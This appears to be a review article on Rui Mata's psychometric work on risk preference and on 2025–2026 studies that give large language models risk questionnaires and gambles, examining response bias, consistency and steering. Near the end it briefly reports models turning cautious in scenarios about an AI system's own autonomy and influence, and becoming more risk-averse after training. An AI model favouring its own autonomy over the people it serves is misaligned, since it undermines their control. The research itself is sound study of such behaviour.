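# Rui Mata and the measurement of risk preference in large language models

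## What risk preference is and how Mata's group measures it in people

Rui Mata is a psychologist who heads the Center for Cognitive and Decision Sciences at the University of Basel. Mata studies how people perceive risk and respond to it, and how both change over a lifetime. In much of this work, Mata examines whether the tests that psychologists and economists use for risk preference measure the same thing, and whether it is stable over time. In 2017 Mata and four co-authors published results from one of the largest batteries of such tests, which Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff later used on 56 large language models. Interpreting a model's score requires knowing how people score on the same tests.

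Risk preference is a person's tendency to choose options with uncertain and possibly bad outcomes over safer ones. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) explain in *Risk Preference* that the word "risk" has two meanings in this research. Economists usually mean variance in returns, whether the returns are gains or losses. Psychologists mean the chance of loss or harm that comes with something rewarding, such as taking drugs. A free gamble that pays either $4 or nothing is risky to an economist, although the player cannot lose money.

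### Three kinds of test

On a self-report scale, people rate their willingness to take risks. *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) presents a widely used example that covers five areas of life. Respondents rate, for instance, how likely they would be to go whitewater rafting when the river is high.

In a behavioral task, researchers infer risk preference from people's choices, often with real money at stake. The simplest kind is a choice between two lotteries, such as $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth $3.20 on average, so a person who takes the $3 gives up an average of 20 cents for certainty. In the balloon task, each pump inflates a virtual balloon and adds to the player's winnings, but the balloon may burst at any pump, and the player then loses those winnings. The usual score is the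 average number of pumps.

A frequency measure asks how often someone does a specific risky thing, for example, "How many cigarettes do you smoke per day?" The answer is still self-reported, but it concerns behavior that another person could in principle observe.

Psychologists judge such tests by several properties. Internal consistency is how strongly answers to the items of one test correlate with each other. Temporal stability is how well respondents keep their rank order when they take the test again later. A test still counts as stable if everyone grows more cautious with age, as long as the boldest people remain the boldest. Convergent validity is how well different tests of the same trait agree.

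A test can have internal consistency without convergent validity. Suppose a test consists of ten choices like the one between $3 and the gamble on $4. Anna, who likes arithmetic, works out the averages and gambles nine times. Ben gambles five times, and Carla, who dislikes percentages, gambles once. People who gamble on one item tend to gamble on the others, so internal consistency is high. If all three choose the same way six months later, temporal stability is high too. Then they play the balloon task, which shows no percentages, and Carla pumps the most and Anna the least. The two tests rank them differently, so convergent validity is low, probably because liking or disliking arithmetic affected their choices on the lottery test.

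### One day, 39 measures

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni, Mata and two colleagues gave 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 a full day of tests in Basel or Berlin. Few researchers had given the same people many tests of different kinds before. The tests produced 39 measures: 22 self-report scores, nine scores from eight behavioral tasks, and eight frequency measures. Seven of the eight behavioral tasks involved money. Participants began with a bonus of 15 Swiss francs or 10 euros, which they could at best double and at worst lose. Six months later, 109 of the Berlin participants took all the tests again.

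On average, the self-report scores correlated with one another at 0.20, the frequency measures at 0.18, and the behavioral tasks at only 0.08. (A correlation of 1 means that one measure predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict it.) The average correlation between self-report scores and behavioral tasks was 0.06, so a person's answers on a typical scale account for less than half a percent of the variation on a typical task. Frey and colleagues also ranked all the participants on every measure and averaged each person's ranks. For the behavioral tasks, these averages were almost what random ranking would produce.

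They then looked for a general factor of risk preference, much as intelligence researchers extract a general factor, *g*, from many mental tests. They used a bifactor model, which splits the variation in people's scores between one factor that can influence every measure and several narrower factors that are independent of it. They found a general factor, R, which accounted for 61% of the variation that the model explained. Narrower factors, such as health, financial and recreational risk taking, accounted for the rest. But the model explained only 31% of all the variation, so R accounted for about 19% of the total. Similar models in intelligence research explain around 50% of the total variation.

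R explained substantial variation in the self-report scores and in frequency measures such as smoking, but almost none in the behavioral tasks, so it is a general factor of what people report about themselves. It was also very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between people's standing on R and their standing six months later. The average correlations were 0.68 for single self-report scores, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for behavioral tasks. Frey and colleagues checked whether the self-report scores looked stable only because everyone gave nearly the same answer each time, and found that these scores differed between people about as much as the task scores did.

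In 2018, Mata and colleagues pooled published retest data and found that people's lottery choices correlated at about 0.2 with their choices five years earlier, while their self-reports correlated at about 0.5 over the same interval. They concluded that self-reported risk preference may count as a "moderately stable, general psychological trait", and that behavioral tasks were surprisingly little use for finding such a trait.

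### The larger survey of 2025

The 2017 sample was young and healthy, and the retest group was small. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), with Mata as senior author, used data from long-running surveys that question the same people repeatedly. The team found 33 usable surveys, with 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents.

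Retest correlations fall as the gap between two tests grows, so a raw average would mix short gaps with long ones. Bagaïni and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to them:

$$r_t = \text{rel} \times \left(\text{change} \times (\text{stab}^{\,t} - 1) + 1\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the correlation between two tests taken $t$ years apart. Reliability, *rel*, is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. *Change* is the part of that share that depends on shifting circumstances, and *stab* is how far those circumstances persist from one year to the next. The correlation equals *rel* when no time passes between the tests and falls toward *rel* × (1 − *change*) over many years.

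Reliability was 0.61 for self-report scales, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioral tasks. Among the frequency measures, it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for questions about ethical conduct. The behavioral tasks were less reliable than every other construct in the comparison, including mood. Their low reliability is more striking because longer tests are generally more reliable, and most of the tasks had many trials while most of the self-report measures were a single question.

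| Type of measure | Retest after six months, Frey and colleagues | Average correlation within the type, Frey and colleagues | Reliability, Bagaïni and colleagues | Average correlation within the type, Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report scales | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency measures | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioral tasks | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

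Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs of measures. Between types, it was 0.15 for self-report scales and behavioral tasks, 0.06 for self-report scales and frequency measures, and 0.02 for tasks and frequency measures. This reverses the 2017 pattern, in which self-reports agreed better with frequency measures (0.13) than with tasks (0.06). The reversal may partly reflect subject matter, because measures correlate more when they concern the same area of life, and the surveys seldom asked about the same area in both ways. Frequency measures also reflect opportunity, since a person without a car cannot drive recklessly, and sometimes addiction. Even so, the case that R extends to real-life risk taking looks weaker than it did in 2017. Bagaïni and colleagues were accordingly more cautious in 2025 than Mata and colleagues were in 2018. They doubt that the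 various measures capture the same thing and think it may be too early to settle the status of risk preference as a construct.

### Why self-reports and tasks disagree

One explanation is random error, which pulls any correlation toward zero and arises when people lose concentration or click carelessly. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2015) estimated that error makes up 30–40% of the variance in measures of risk attitude, based on repeated surveys of undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology. In their simulations, two measures of the same attitude with that much error correlate at only 0.6 to 0.7. When they asked for each measure twice and used the duplicates to correct for the error, several risk measures were fairly closely related. For one popular lottery task, *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in a Popular Risk-Aversion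 Task?* estimates that the error is large enough to halve the apparent effect of risk preference on other outcomes.

Measurement noise generally keeps two measures from correlating above the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For an average self-report scale and an average task in the 2017 data, that ceiling is about 0.56, and the observed correlation was 0.06. The divide between tasks and self-reports remained after Frey and colleagues corrected their correlations for error. Noise could explain more of the disagreement in the 2025 data. Two tasks with a reliability of 0.25 each have a ceiling of 0.25, and the observed average among tasks was 0.20, so noise could account for much of the disagreement between tasks. For a task and a self-report scale, the ceiling is about 0.39 and the observed correlation was 0.15. These ceilings are rough because they are calculated from averages.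 Bagaïni and colleagues themselves see little support for noise as the main cause, because the reliability of a pair of measures explained under 1% of the variation in how well pairs agreed.

Some of the unreliability comes from what the tasks were designed to do. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) point out in *The reliability paradox* that a laboratory task can produce a robust effect and still measure differences between people poorly. Experimenters favor tasks in which nearly everyone reacts the same way to a change in conditions. When people differ so little, a small measurement error is enough to change how they rank.

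Another explanation is that the tasks measure different things. For example, when people read the odds, most choose the sure $3 over the gamble on $4, but when they learn the odds by clicking on two buttons and watching the payouts, most prefer the gamble, according to *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty*. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports that, across many experiments with a safe and a risky option, choices shift by an average of 18.7 percentage points between reading the odds and sampling the payouts. *Three gaps and what they may mean for risk preference* (Hertwig, Wulff and Mata, 2019) treats this as one of three separate gaps, along with the gap between behavior and self-report and the gap in temporal stability. Tasks also differ in how much memory and learning they demand. Older adults appear more willing than younger ones to take risks in some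 tasks and less willing in others, which Mata and colleagues attribute partly to the learning involved.

Palminteri and Chevallier (2018), in *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?*, also suggest that low retest figures may reflect real change in people rather than a flaw in the tasks. A task may correctly measure a person's attitude to risk at that moment, while the attitude changes with mood, arousal and time of day. They propose testing the same people many times and averaging the results, which would separate a lasting trait from passing states.

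The remaining explanation is that when people rate their willingness to take risks, they may be consulting memories of their own lives, which change little over six months. In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) asked 3,493 people in Germany to rate themselves from 0 to 10 and then explain their answer. Investments, relationships, traffic and careers came up most often. Among those who named an identifiable risk, 53% clearly described one they had taken and only 2% one they had avoided. Outside readers who saw only these short explanations guessed the writers' ratings with a correlation of 0.27, which is modest but well above the usual correlation between self-reports and tasks. Because respondents gave their reasons after the rating, some of the memories may be justifications.

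On this account, a self-report averages over years of decisions with real stakes, whereas a lottery captures one unfamiliar decision about a few euros. But the agreement among self-reports may be partly an artifact. Palminteri and Chevallier note that self-report scales and frequency measures share a questionnaire format and overlapping content, and that people like to present a coherent image of themselves. Frey and colleagues reply with evidence from research on impulsivity, where self-reports correlate at about 0.5 with reports from people who know the respondent, while behavioral tasks correlate with those reports at about 0.1. A wish to look consistent would not by itself make friends and relatives agree with the respondent. The two explanations could both be partly right, and nobody has yet worked out how much each contributes.

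Questionnaires and behavioral tasks also disagree in neighboring fields. In *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control*, people's scores on a task that required them to stop a movement on a signal were largely unrelated to their questionnaire answers. It is ordinary for a participant to report being cautious and then pump the balloon until it bursts, and psychologists do not conclude that this person has no risk preference. Likewise, a mismatch between a language model's questionnaire answers and its lottery choices does not by itself show that the model has no risk preference.

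## What happened when language models took the risk tests

Mata does not appear to have published a study in which language models take risk tests. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave models the battery that Mata co-developed, along with a personality inventory, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. Wulff has posts at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin and at the University of Basel, and often writes with Mata.

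### How the models took the tests

Meyer and colleagues treated each of 56 models as one respondent. Forty-six were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These were nearly all the models on the sharing site Hugging Face that had 1 to 70 billion parameters and had been trained to follow instructions. The other ten were proprietary: three Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and one model each from Google and xAI. They took the risk tests in May 2026.

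The risk battery supplied 24 instruments, each yielding one score. Twenty-one were questionnaire scales, and three were tasks in which the respondent chooses between gambles. The models also answered a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For comparison, Meyer and colleagues had answers from the 1,507 people who took the risk battery in Basel and Berlin, and from 20,993 people who had filled in the personality inventory.

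The models received each item in a fresh chat, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The wording was the same as for people, with an instruction to act as a respondent and return only one of the permitted answers. The models ran at temperature zero, a setting at which a model always returns its most probable answer. This removes the slips that make human answers noisy.

Six of the tests make no sense if their items are shown separately. These were the balloon task, a card game, a lottery task in which people sample the payouts, and questionnaires on drinking, smoking and gambling. In the balloon task, for example, the decision to pump again depends on how many pumps came before. For these six tests, Meyer and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions of the 1,507 people. At each step, they showed the model what each person had done so far and read off the probability it assigned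 to each possible next answer.

So no model played its own balloon game. A model's probabilities may reflect a prediction of what that person would do next as much as any preference of the model's. The proprietary models did not take these six tests, and Meyer and colleagues dropped two further tasks because those tasks require pictures. The main results on risk come from the other 24 instruments.

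### Separating the trait from the bias

Many questionnaires mix forward-keyed items, such as "I enjoy taking chances", where a high answer indicates more of the trait, with reverse-keyed items, such as "I like to play it safe", where a high answer indicates less. The mixture helps to detect response bias, a tendency to favor one end of a scale or one option label whatever the item says. A respondent who strongly agrees with both of these statements probably favors high numbers.

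Meyer and colleagues express this in an equation for the answer $x_{ij}$ that respondent $i$ gives to item $j$:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed items. A strong trait therefore raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a positive bias raises both.

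Because of this difference, two averages are enough to estimate both quantities. If $\bar{R}_f$ is a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and $\bar{R}_r$ the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, then

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r), \qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

Suppose a model answers a risk questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5 and averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed items. Half the difference is 0.2, so the trait estimate is 3.2, barely above the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 4.0, so the bias is +1.0. The table compares this model with two other invented respondents. The last column gives the score from the reverse-keyed items after the usual recoding, which subtracts each answer from 6 so that higher scores always mean more risk taking.

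| Respondent | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait | Bias | Score from forward items only | Score from recoded reverse items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold person without bias | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Model in the example | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | +1.0 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Model that always answers 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The model in the example looks exactly as bold as the person when scored only on the forward-keyed items, but cautious when scored only on the reverse-keyed ones. The gap between its two scores is always twice the bias, so a researcher could make the same model look bold or cautious by choosing which items to use. With equal numbers of both kinds, the bias cancels out and the score is 3.2.

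Lottery tasks can mislead in the same way. A model that answers "B" to every problem appears to take every risk if B is always the gamble, and to avoid every risk if B is always the safe option. Only a task that puts the gamble under A in some problems and under B in others can expose the habit. Meyer and colleagues introduce the term "response orthogonality" for the proportion of a test's items on which trait and bias lead to opposite answers. It is zero when all the items are keyed the same way, and a test with half its items reversed is fully balanced.

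### What the answers showed

Meyer and colleagues began with the personality inventory because it has roughly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. They correlated the forward and reverse averages across respondents. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because both averages rise and fall together. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models.

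The correlation $\rho$ also gives the share of variation between respondents that comes from bias, $(1 + \rho)/2$. For neuroticism, that share is 9% in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, it was 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. These shares apply to the personality inventory, not the risk battery.

Five of the open models gave the same number for every item on the inventory. Without them, the correlations stayed between +0.55 and +0.74, which corresponds to bias shares of about 78–87%, so those five models do not explain the result. Larger open models were slightly less biased on every trait, but none of the correlations between size and bias was statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones.

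The proprietary models were as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. When Meyer and colleagues compared them with the average of all the human answers instead, the models were more biased on every trait. They prefer this comparison because it removes the noise in individual answers. But averaging also lets people who favor high numbers cancel out people who favor low ones, which makes humans look less biased than a typical individual is.

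Only nine of the 24 risk tests contain enough items of both kinds for this analysis: three scores from an impulsiveness questionnaire, four from a sensation-seeking questionnaire, and two of the gambling tasks. The DOSPERT scale, which asks about activities such as whitewater rafting, is not among them. For the whole battery, Meyer and colleagues therefore examined whether internal consistency, measured as the average correlation between a test's items after recoding, depends on response orthogonality.

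If bias alone drives the answers, a test's apparent reliability should depend on how many of its items are reverse-keyed. In a ten-item test, for example, any two raw answers might correlate at 0.6 across models because some models tend to give high numbers and others low ones. If all ten items are forward-keyed, the average correlation is 0.6 and the test appears highly reliable. If five are reverse-keyed, recoding turns 25 of the 45 correlations negative and the average drops to −0.07, even though the models answered in the same way.

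The real data followed this pattern closely. Across the 24 risk instruments and the five personality traits, response orthogonality and internal consistency correlated at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. Orthogonality therefore accounts for about 90% of the differences in consistency between tests for models and about 17% for people (the squares of the correlations). On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 in models, well above the human level. Cronbach's alpha, the usual summary of internal consistency, ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on these tests, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a good test. On balanced tests, the models' average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one behavioral task. People's answers stayed consistent on balanced tests.

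Tests with many reverse-keyed items might also differ from the others in content, which could produce part of this correlation. The correlation in people who took the same tests gives an idea of how much, and it is far smaller. The pattern held in all ten ways Meyer and colleagues questioned the models, including showing earlier items, reading off answer probabilities and reversing the order of the options, and the correlation was never weaker than −0.83. Difficulty with words like "not" didn't explain it either. Only one of the 30 items on the impulsiveness questionnaire contains an explicit negation, and leaving out the negated reverse-keyed items on the personality inventory changed very little.

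Meyer and colleagues calculated the average size of each model's bias, ignoring direction, across the 14 instruments that had both kinds of item. The least biased model scored 0.15 and the most biased 0.99, while the average human profile scored 0.09. Proprietary models averaged 0.23 and open models 0.48. Bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality traits (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contain more about personality tests, and how people answer them, than about risk tests.

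The cause of the bias is unknown. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, should push all the models toward "yes", but some leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. A tendency to give socially desirable answers would affect the trait estimate rather than the bias, raising agreeableness and lowering neuroticism. Noise can't explain the bias either, because each model's bias was fairly stable in size and direction, especially within one questionnaire. The models therefore differ consistently, but much of the difference is in how they use the answer scale.

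### Whether this means that models have no risk preference

The study gives good reason to distrust a risk score from a test whose items all point the same way. It gives much weaker support for the idea that models have no risk preference, partly because the variance shares measure differences between models and so cannot reveal a disposition that all the models have in common. If 56 models were all equally cautious, with a trait of 2 on the scale from 1 to 5, and differed only in their bias, bias would account for 100% of the variation between them. Internal consistency has the same limitation because it also depends on differences between respondents.

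A shared disposition should still show up in the trait estimates as a cluster away from the midpoint. On the personality inventory, the models clustered near the midpoint of 3, which counts against a strong shared personality. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that always answers 5 also gets an estimate of exactly 3, since its answers contain no information about the trait. There is also reason to expect a shared tendency on risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) report in *AI as Decision-Maker* that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more risk-averse. All 56 models in the panel had some training after the initial stage, so they could share this effect.

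The evidence on the most capable models is also incomplete. The proprietary models took the personality inventory both with and without reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before it answers, but they took the risk tests only without it. A model that reasons might calculate the average payout of each lottery, or check what a reverse-keyed item means before picking a number. It might also behave no differently, and the study cannot show which is true. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) investigates the related question of whether asking a model to explain its decision changes which gamble it takes.

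The two gambling tasks used in the bias calculation each have a flaw. In one, people saw the options in random order, while the models saw them in a fixed order. A habit of picking the first option would therefore mostly average out in people's results but appear as bias in the models' results. In the other task, the order of the options depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. People often avoid gambles over gains and accept them over losses, and a model that did the same would appear to favor one label.

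These flaws matter because Meyer and colleagues conclude that behavioral tasks are "no refuge" from response bias and may be even more sensitive to it than questionnaires. That conclusion is tentative because the main analysis includes only three such tasks, all of them choices between gambles, while the finding for questionnaires is based on many more instruments.

Meyer and colleagues list further limits. They tested each model only in its default state, without a persona prompt (an instruction to answer as a person with given traits). They tested no base models, which have had only the initial stage of training. Their equation leaves out other response patterns, such as a preference for the midpoint or for extreme answers. Ten proprietary models are too few for ordinary statistical tests. The study was exploratory, and they registered no hypotheses in advance.

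Meyer and colleagues also leave open whether the fault lies with the models or with the tests. Many test items, such as "I like to go to parties", presuppose a body or a social life and may be meaningless for a language model. In that case, stable dispositions might appear only on tests designed for models. They therefore warn against "prematurely concluding that LLMs lack dispositions altogether". In support, they cite a paper that Mata did co-write, *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, in which Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue that people who dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors need to justify doing so better.

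## Whether a model's risk attitude holds across tests, prompts and personas

Meyer and colleagues examined whether a model's answers agree within a single test. A model that passed might still lack a lasting attitude to risk. It might answer differently when it faces the same choice again, give questionnaire answers that don't match its choices, or change its attitude when someone rewords the prompt or gives it a role to play. Researchers outside Basel have studied all three possibilities, mostly in 2026, and a model can be consistent in one of these ways but not another.

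### Giving the same answer again

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They used eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15 tokens, and made each offer 50 times. They then estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it would choose the gamble half the time.

The gamble is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 tokens on average. A model that maximizes expected value gambles when the sure amount is 9 or less and takes the sure amount when it is 11 or more. At 10, neither option is better. A cautious model might accept a sure 8, giving up 2 tokens on average, and a bold one might turn down a sure 12. A model that gambles at 9 and switches to the sure amount at 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk-neutral.

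The certainty equivalents of OpenAI's full-size models moved toward the expected value of 10 over successive generations. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Their answers also became more consistent. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both trends occurred because newer models more often calculate the expected value and act on it. The result is 10 whether the prompt describes the odds as "50%" or "5 in 10", and whichever option comes first. A model that acts on this calculation will therefore answer consistently even if it has no other attitude to risk.

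They also gave four models from 2026 37 rewordings of the same gamble and 31 versions with an added sentence, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer. The table shows the gap, in tokens, between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents. For rewordings and added sentences, it leaves out the most extreme fifth of the variants.

| Model | Option order switched | Prompt reworded | Sentence added | Answer format changed |
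|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.43 |

Three of the four models hardly changed their answers when the options swapped places, so a preference for the first or second option cannot explain their steadiness. Claude Opus 5 shifted by almost a full token, about a tenth of the gamble's value. The study's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable model, but its own numbers show that Opus 5 is the least stable, since lower numbers mean steadier answers. The result for the other three is solid, but it covers only one small gamble with even odds.

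Two further findings support the expected-value explanation. Earlier OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all eleven offers together or reasoned before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. The team also had two other models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices in which a model had rejected the option with the higher expected value. Most of the older models had calculated the expected value correctly but then based their choice on details of the story. Newer models more often ignored the story. Among choices that maximized expected value, the share with reasoning that never engaged with the story rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model made a choice.

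Other rules can have the same stabilizing effect. In scenarios where a bad outcome would close a bridge or lead regulators to seize a bank, models that avoided the gamble kept avoiding it under almost any wording. Their choices varied much more when the prompt didn't specify whether to maximize a quantity or show restraint.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* tested 20 models and 360 people on choices between pairs of gambles, and switched the order of the options. The choices of frontier reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary player who always maximizes expected value. For conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5. For people, it was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference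 between reasoning and conversational models.

Reasoning models made almost the same choices in either order, while conversational models often changed theirs. A lottery test with a fixed order can therefore give a badly wrong measure of a conversational model's risk attitude. The proprietary models that Meyer and colleagues tested might also have shown less bias on lotteries if they had been able to reason first.

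Asking for a one-sentence explanation also moved most conversational models closer to maximizing expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of that shift. More than half of the reasoning models barely changed their choices in response to either request. When the prompt listed 20 or 100 past payouts instead of the odds, all the frontier models moved away from maximizing expected value, the conversational ones dramatically. These results come from only three basic pairs of gambles.

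Consistency would be better evidence of a risk attitude in tasks where a model cannot just calculate the answer. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), Sun, Min and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Florida, gave six models and 100 people three such tasks: steering a drone through wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and dividing money among three assets. They asked for a danger rating from 0 to 100 and placed each decision on a five-step scale from cautious to aggressive. Comparing decisions made at the same danger rating distinguishes a model that chooses a risky option because it rates the danger as low from one that rates the danger as high and chooses the option anyway.

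Most models repeated their decisions when they faced identical conditions 30 times. At similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time, averaged over the three tasks, compared with 80.3% for Grok 4. Sun and colleagues then ranked the models from most cautious to most aggressive. Five of the six kept the same order in every task, but Grok 4 was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the triage and investment tasks. The perfect agreement the team reports across the three tasks therefore depends on excluding Grok 4. With all six models, the triage and investment rankings still match perfectly, but the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others is 0.33, which is not statistically significant.

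The team does not report changing the order of the options or the direction of the scales. On the triage scale, 1 is the most urgent and thus the most cautious answer, and the investment prompt always lists the safest asset first. A model that favors low numbers and first options would look cautious on both tasks, the two whose rankings agree perfectly. Response bias is unlikely to explain all of the agreement, because five models kept their order in the drone task, which scores a series of moves instead of a number on a scale. But until someone reverses the triage scale and shuffles the assets, the rankings are weaker evidence of a stable attitude than they appear.

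### Whether questionnaire answers match choices

People's self-reports and choices barely agree, so a mismatch in models would not be unusual, but it would be a problem for anyone who hopes to predict a model's behavior from a questionnaire. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues looked for agreement between self-reports and behavior in 11 models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026). They covered four areas: risk taking, honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias. The risk task was a card game in which turning over more cards can bring larger gains but also a loss.

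Broad personality traits predict specific behavior poorly even in people, so Kocielnik and colleagues also asked the models about the game itself, for instance whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. They ran each model about 54 times with different settings and system prompts, and correlated its stated intentions with its play across these runs. When the questions and the game were in the same conversation, the correlation was 0.22, so stated intentions accounted for about 5% of the variation in play. In separate conversations, where the model could not see its earlier answers, the correlation was 0.12, or about 1.4% of the variation. The difference between the two correlations is not statistically significant. Big Five scores predicted essentially none of the variation in play.

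For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 within a single conversation to −0.07 across separate ones, so the apparent agreement came from having the model's own answers in its context. The correlation for honesty fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53.

The correlation between a model's stated intentions about risk and its play is weak partly because the measurements are unsteady. Between the two kinds of session, stated intentions correlated at only 0.23 and play at 0.41. This limits the correlation between intentions and play to roughly 0.31 (the square root of the product of those two figures), and the observed 0.12 is well below that. Correlations found in people are about as low, but they compare different people, while this one compares runs of the same model.

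Kocielnik and colleagues guarded against response bias by asking about two opposite strategies, avoiding losses and seeking gains, and checking the difference between the answers. They also used separate conversations. Under these conditions, they do not count risk taking among the areas where a link between statements and behavior holds broadly.

A questionnaire and a game are very different prompts, and each may put a model in a different internal state, which could hide a disposition common to both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, addressed this by directly changing the internal activity of four small open models. They recorded a model's activity while it processed contrasting texts, such as descriptions of a thrill-seeker and of a cautious person, and calculated the average difference in activity.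 They added this difference, called a steering direction, to the model's activity while it filled in questionnaires or played the card game and the balloon task.

They compared each effect with those of random directions and counted it only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. Directions built from trait descriptions changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behavior in none of 40. The median effect on self-reports was 6.6 standard deviations for descriptions of risk taking and 8.9 for Big Five profiles. On behavior, both medians were below 1. Directions built from the model's own choices changed behavior in all 16 combinations, with a median effect of 42.1 standard deviations, while their median effect on self-reports was 1.8.

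Directions built from choices in one task kept only 7% of their effect in the other. These methods therefore found no single internal setting for risky behavior in the models, let alone one that also governed self-reports. Directions built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" moved both self-reports and behavior, but only 32% of their effect on behavior remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface features such as references to large quantities. By combining directions, they could even push self-reports and behavior opposite ways.

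Response bias could account for some of the change in self-reports, because on one of the two questionnaires, the DOSPERT scale, a push toward high ratings looks the same as a push toward risk taking. When the team removed directions associated with answer format, agreement with items and other surface features, about two-thirds of the effect on self-reports remained, so bias is probably not the main explanation. The experiment shows that self-reported and behavioral risk taking can change separately in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary use or whether it happens in larger models.

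### Changing the stakes and the story

Raising the stakes of a gamble, unlike rewording it, changes the choice itself, and the newer models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with average payouts from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payout for certainty. This discount grew from about 5% to about 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. A 15% discount means accepting a sure $8.5 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at all stakes.

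Poor arithmetic cannot explain the caution, because the prompt stated the expected value. A simple response bias doesn't explain it well either. In this prompt, "accept" always meant taking the sure amount, so a habit of accepting would look like caution, but a constant habit would not produce more caution at higher stakes. Expected-value maximization therefore explains the models' steady answers to the token gamble, but it is not their general policy.

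The team also wrote thirteen realistic scenarios, such as choosing a crop variety or investing a teachers' pension fund. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became cautious with the pension fund. Claude Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six scenarios, especially those about an AI system's own autonomy and influence.

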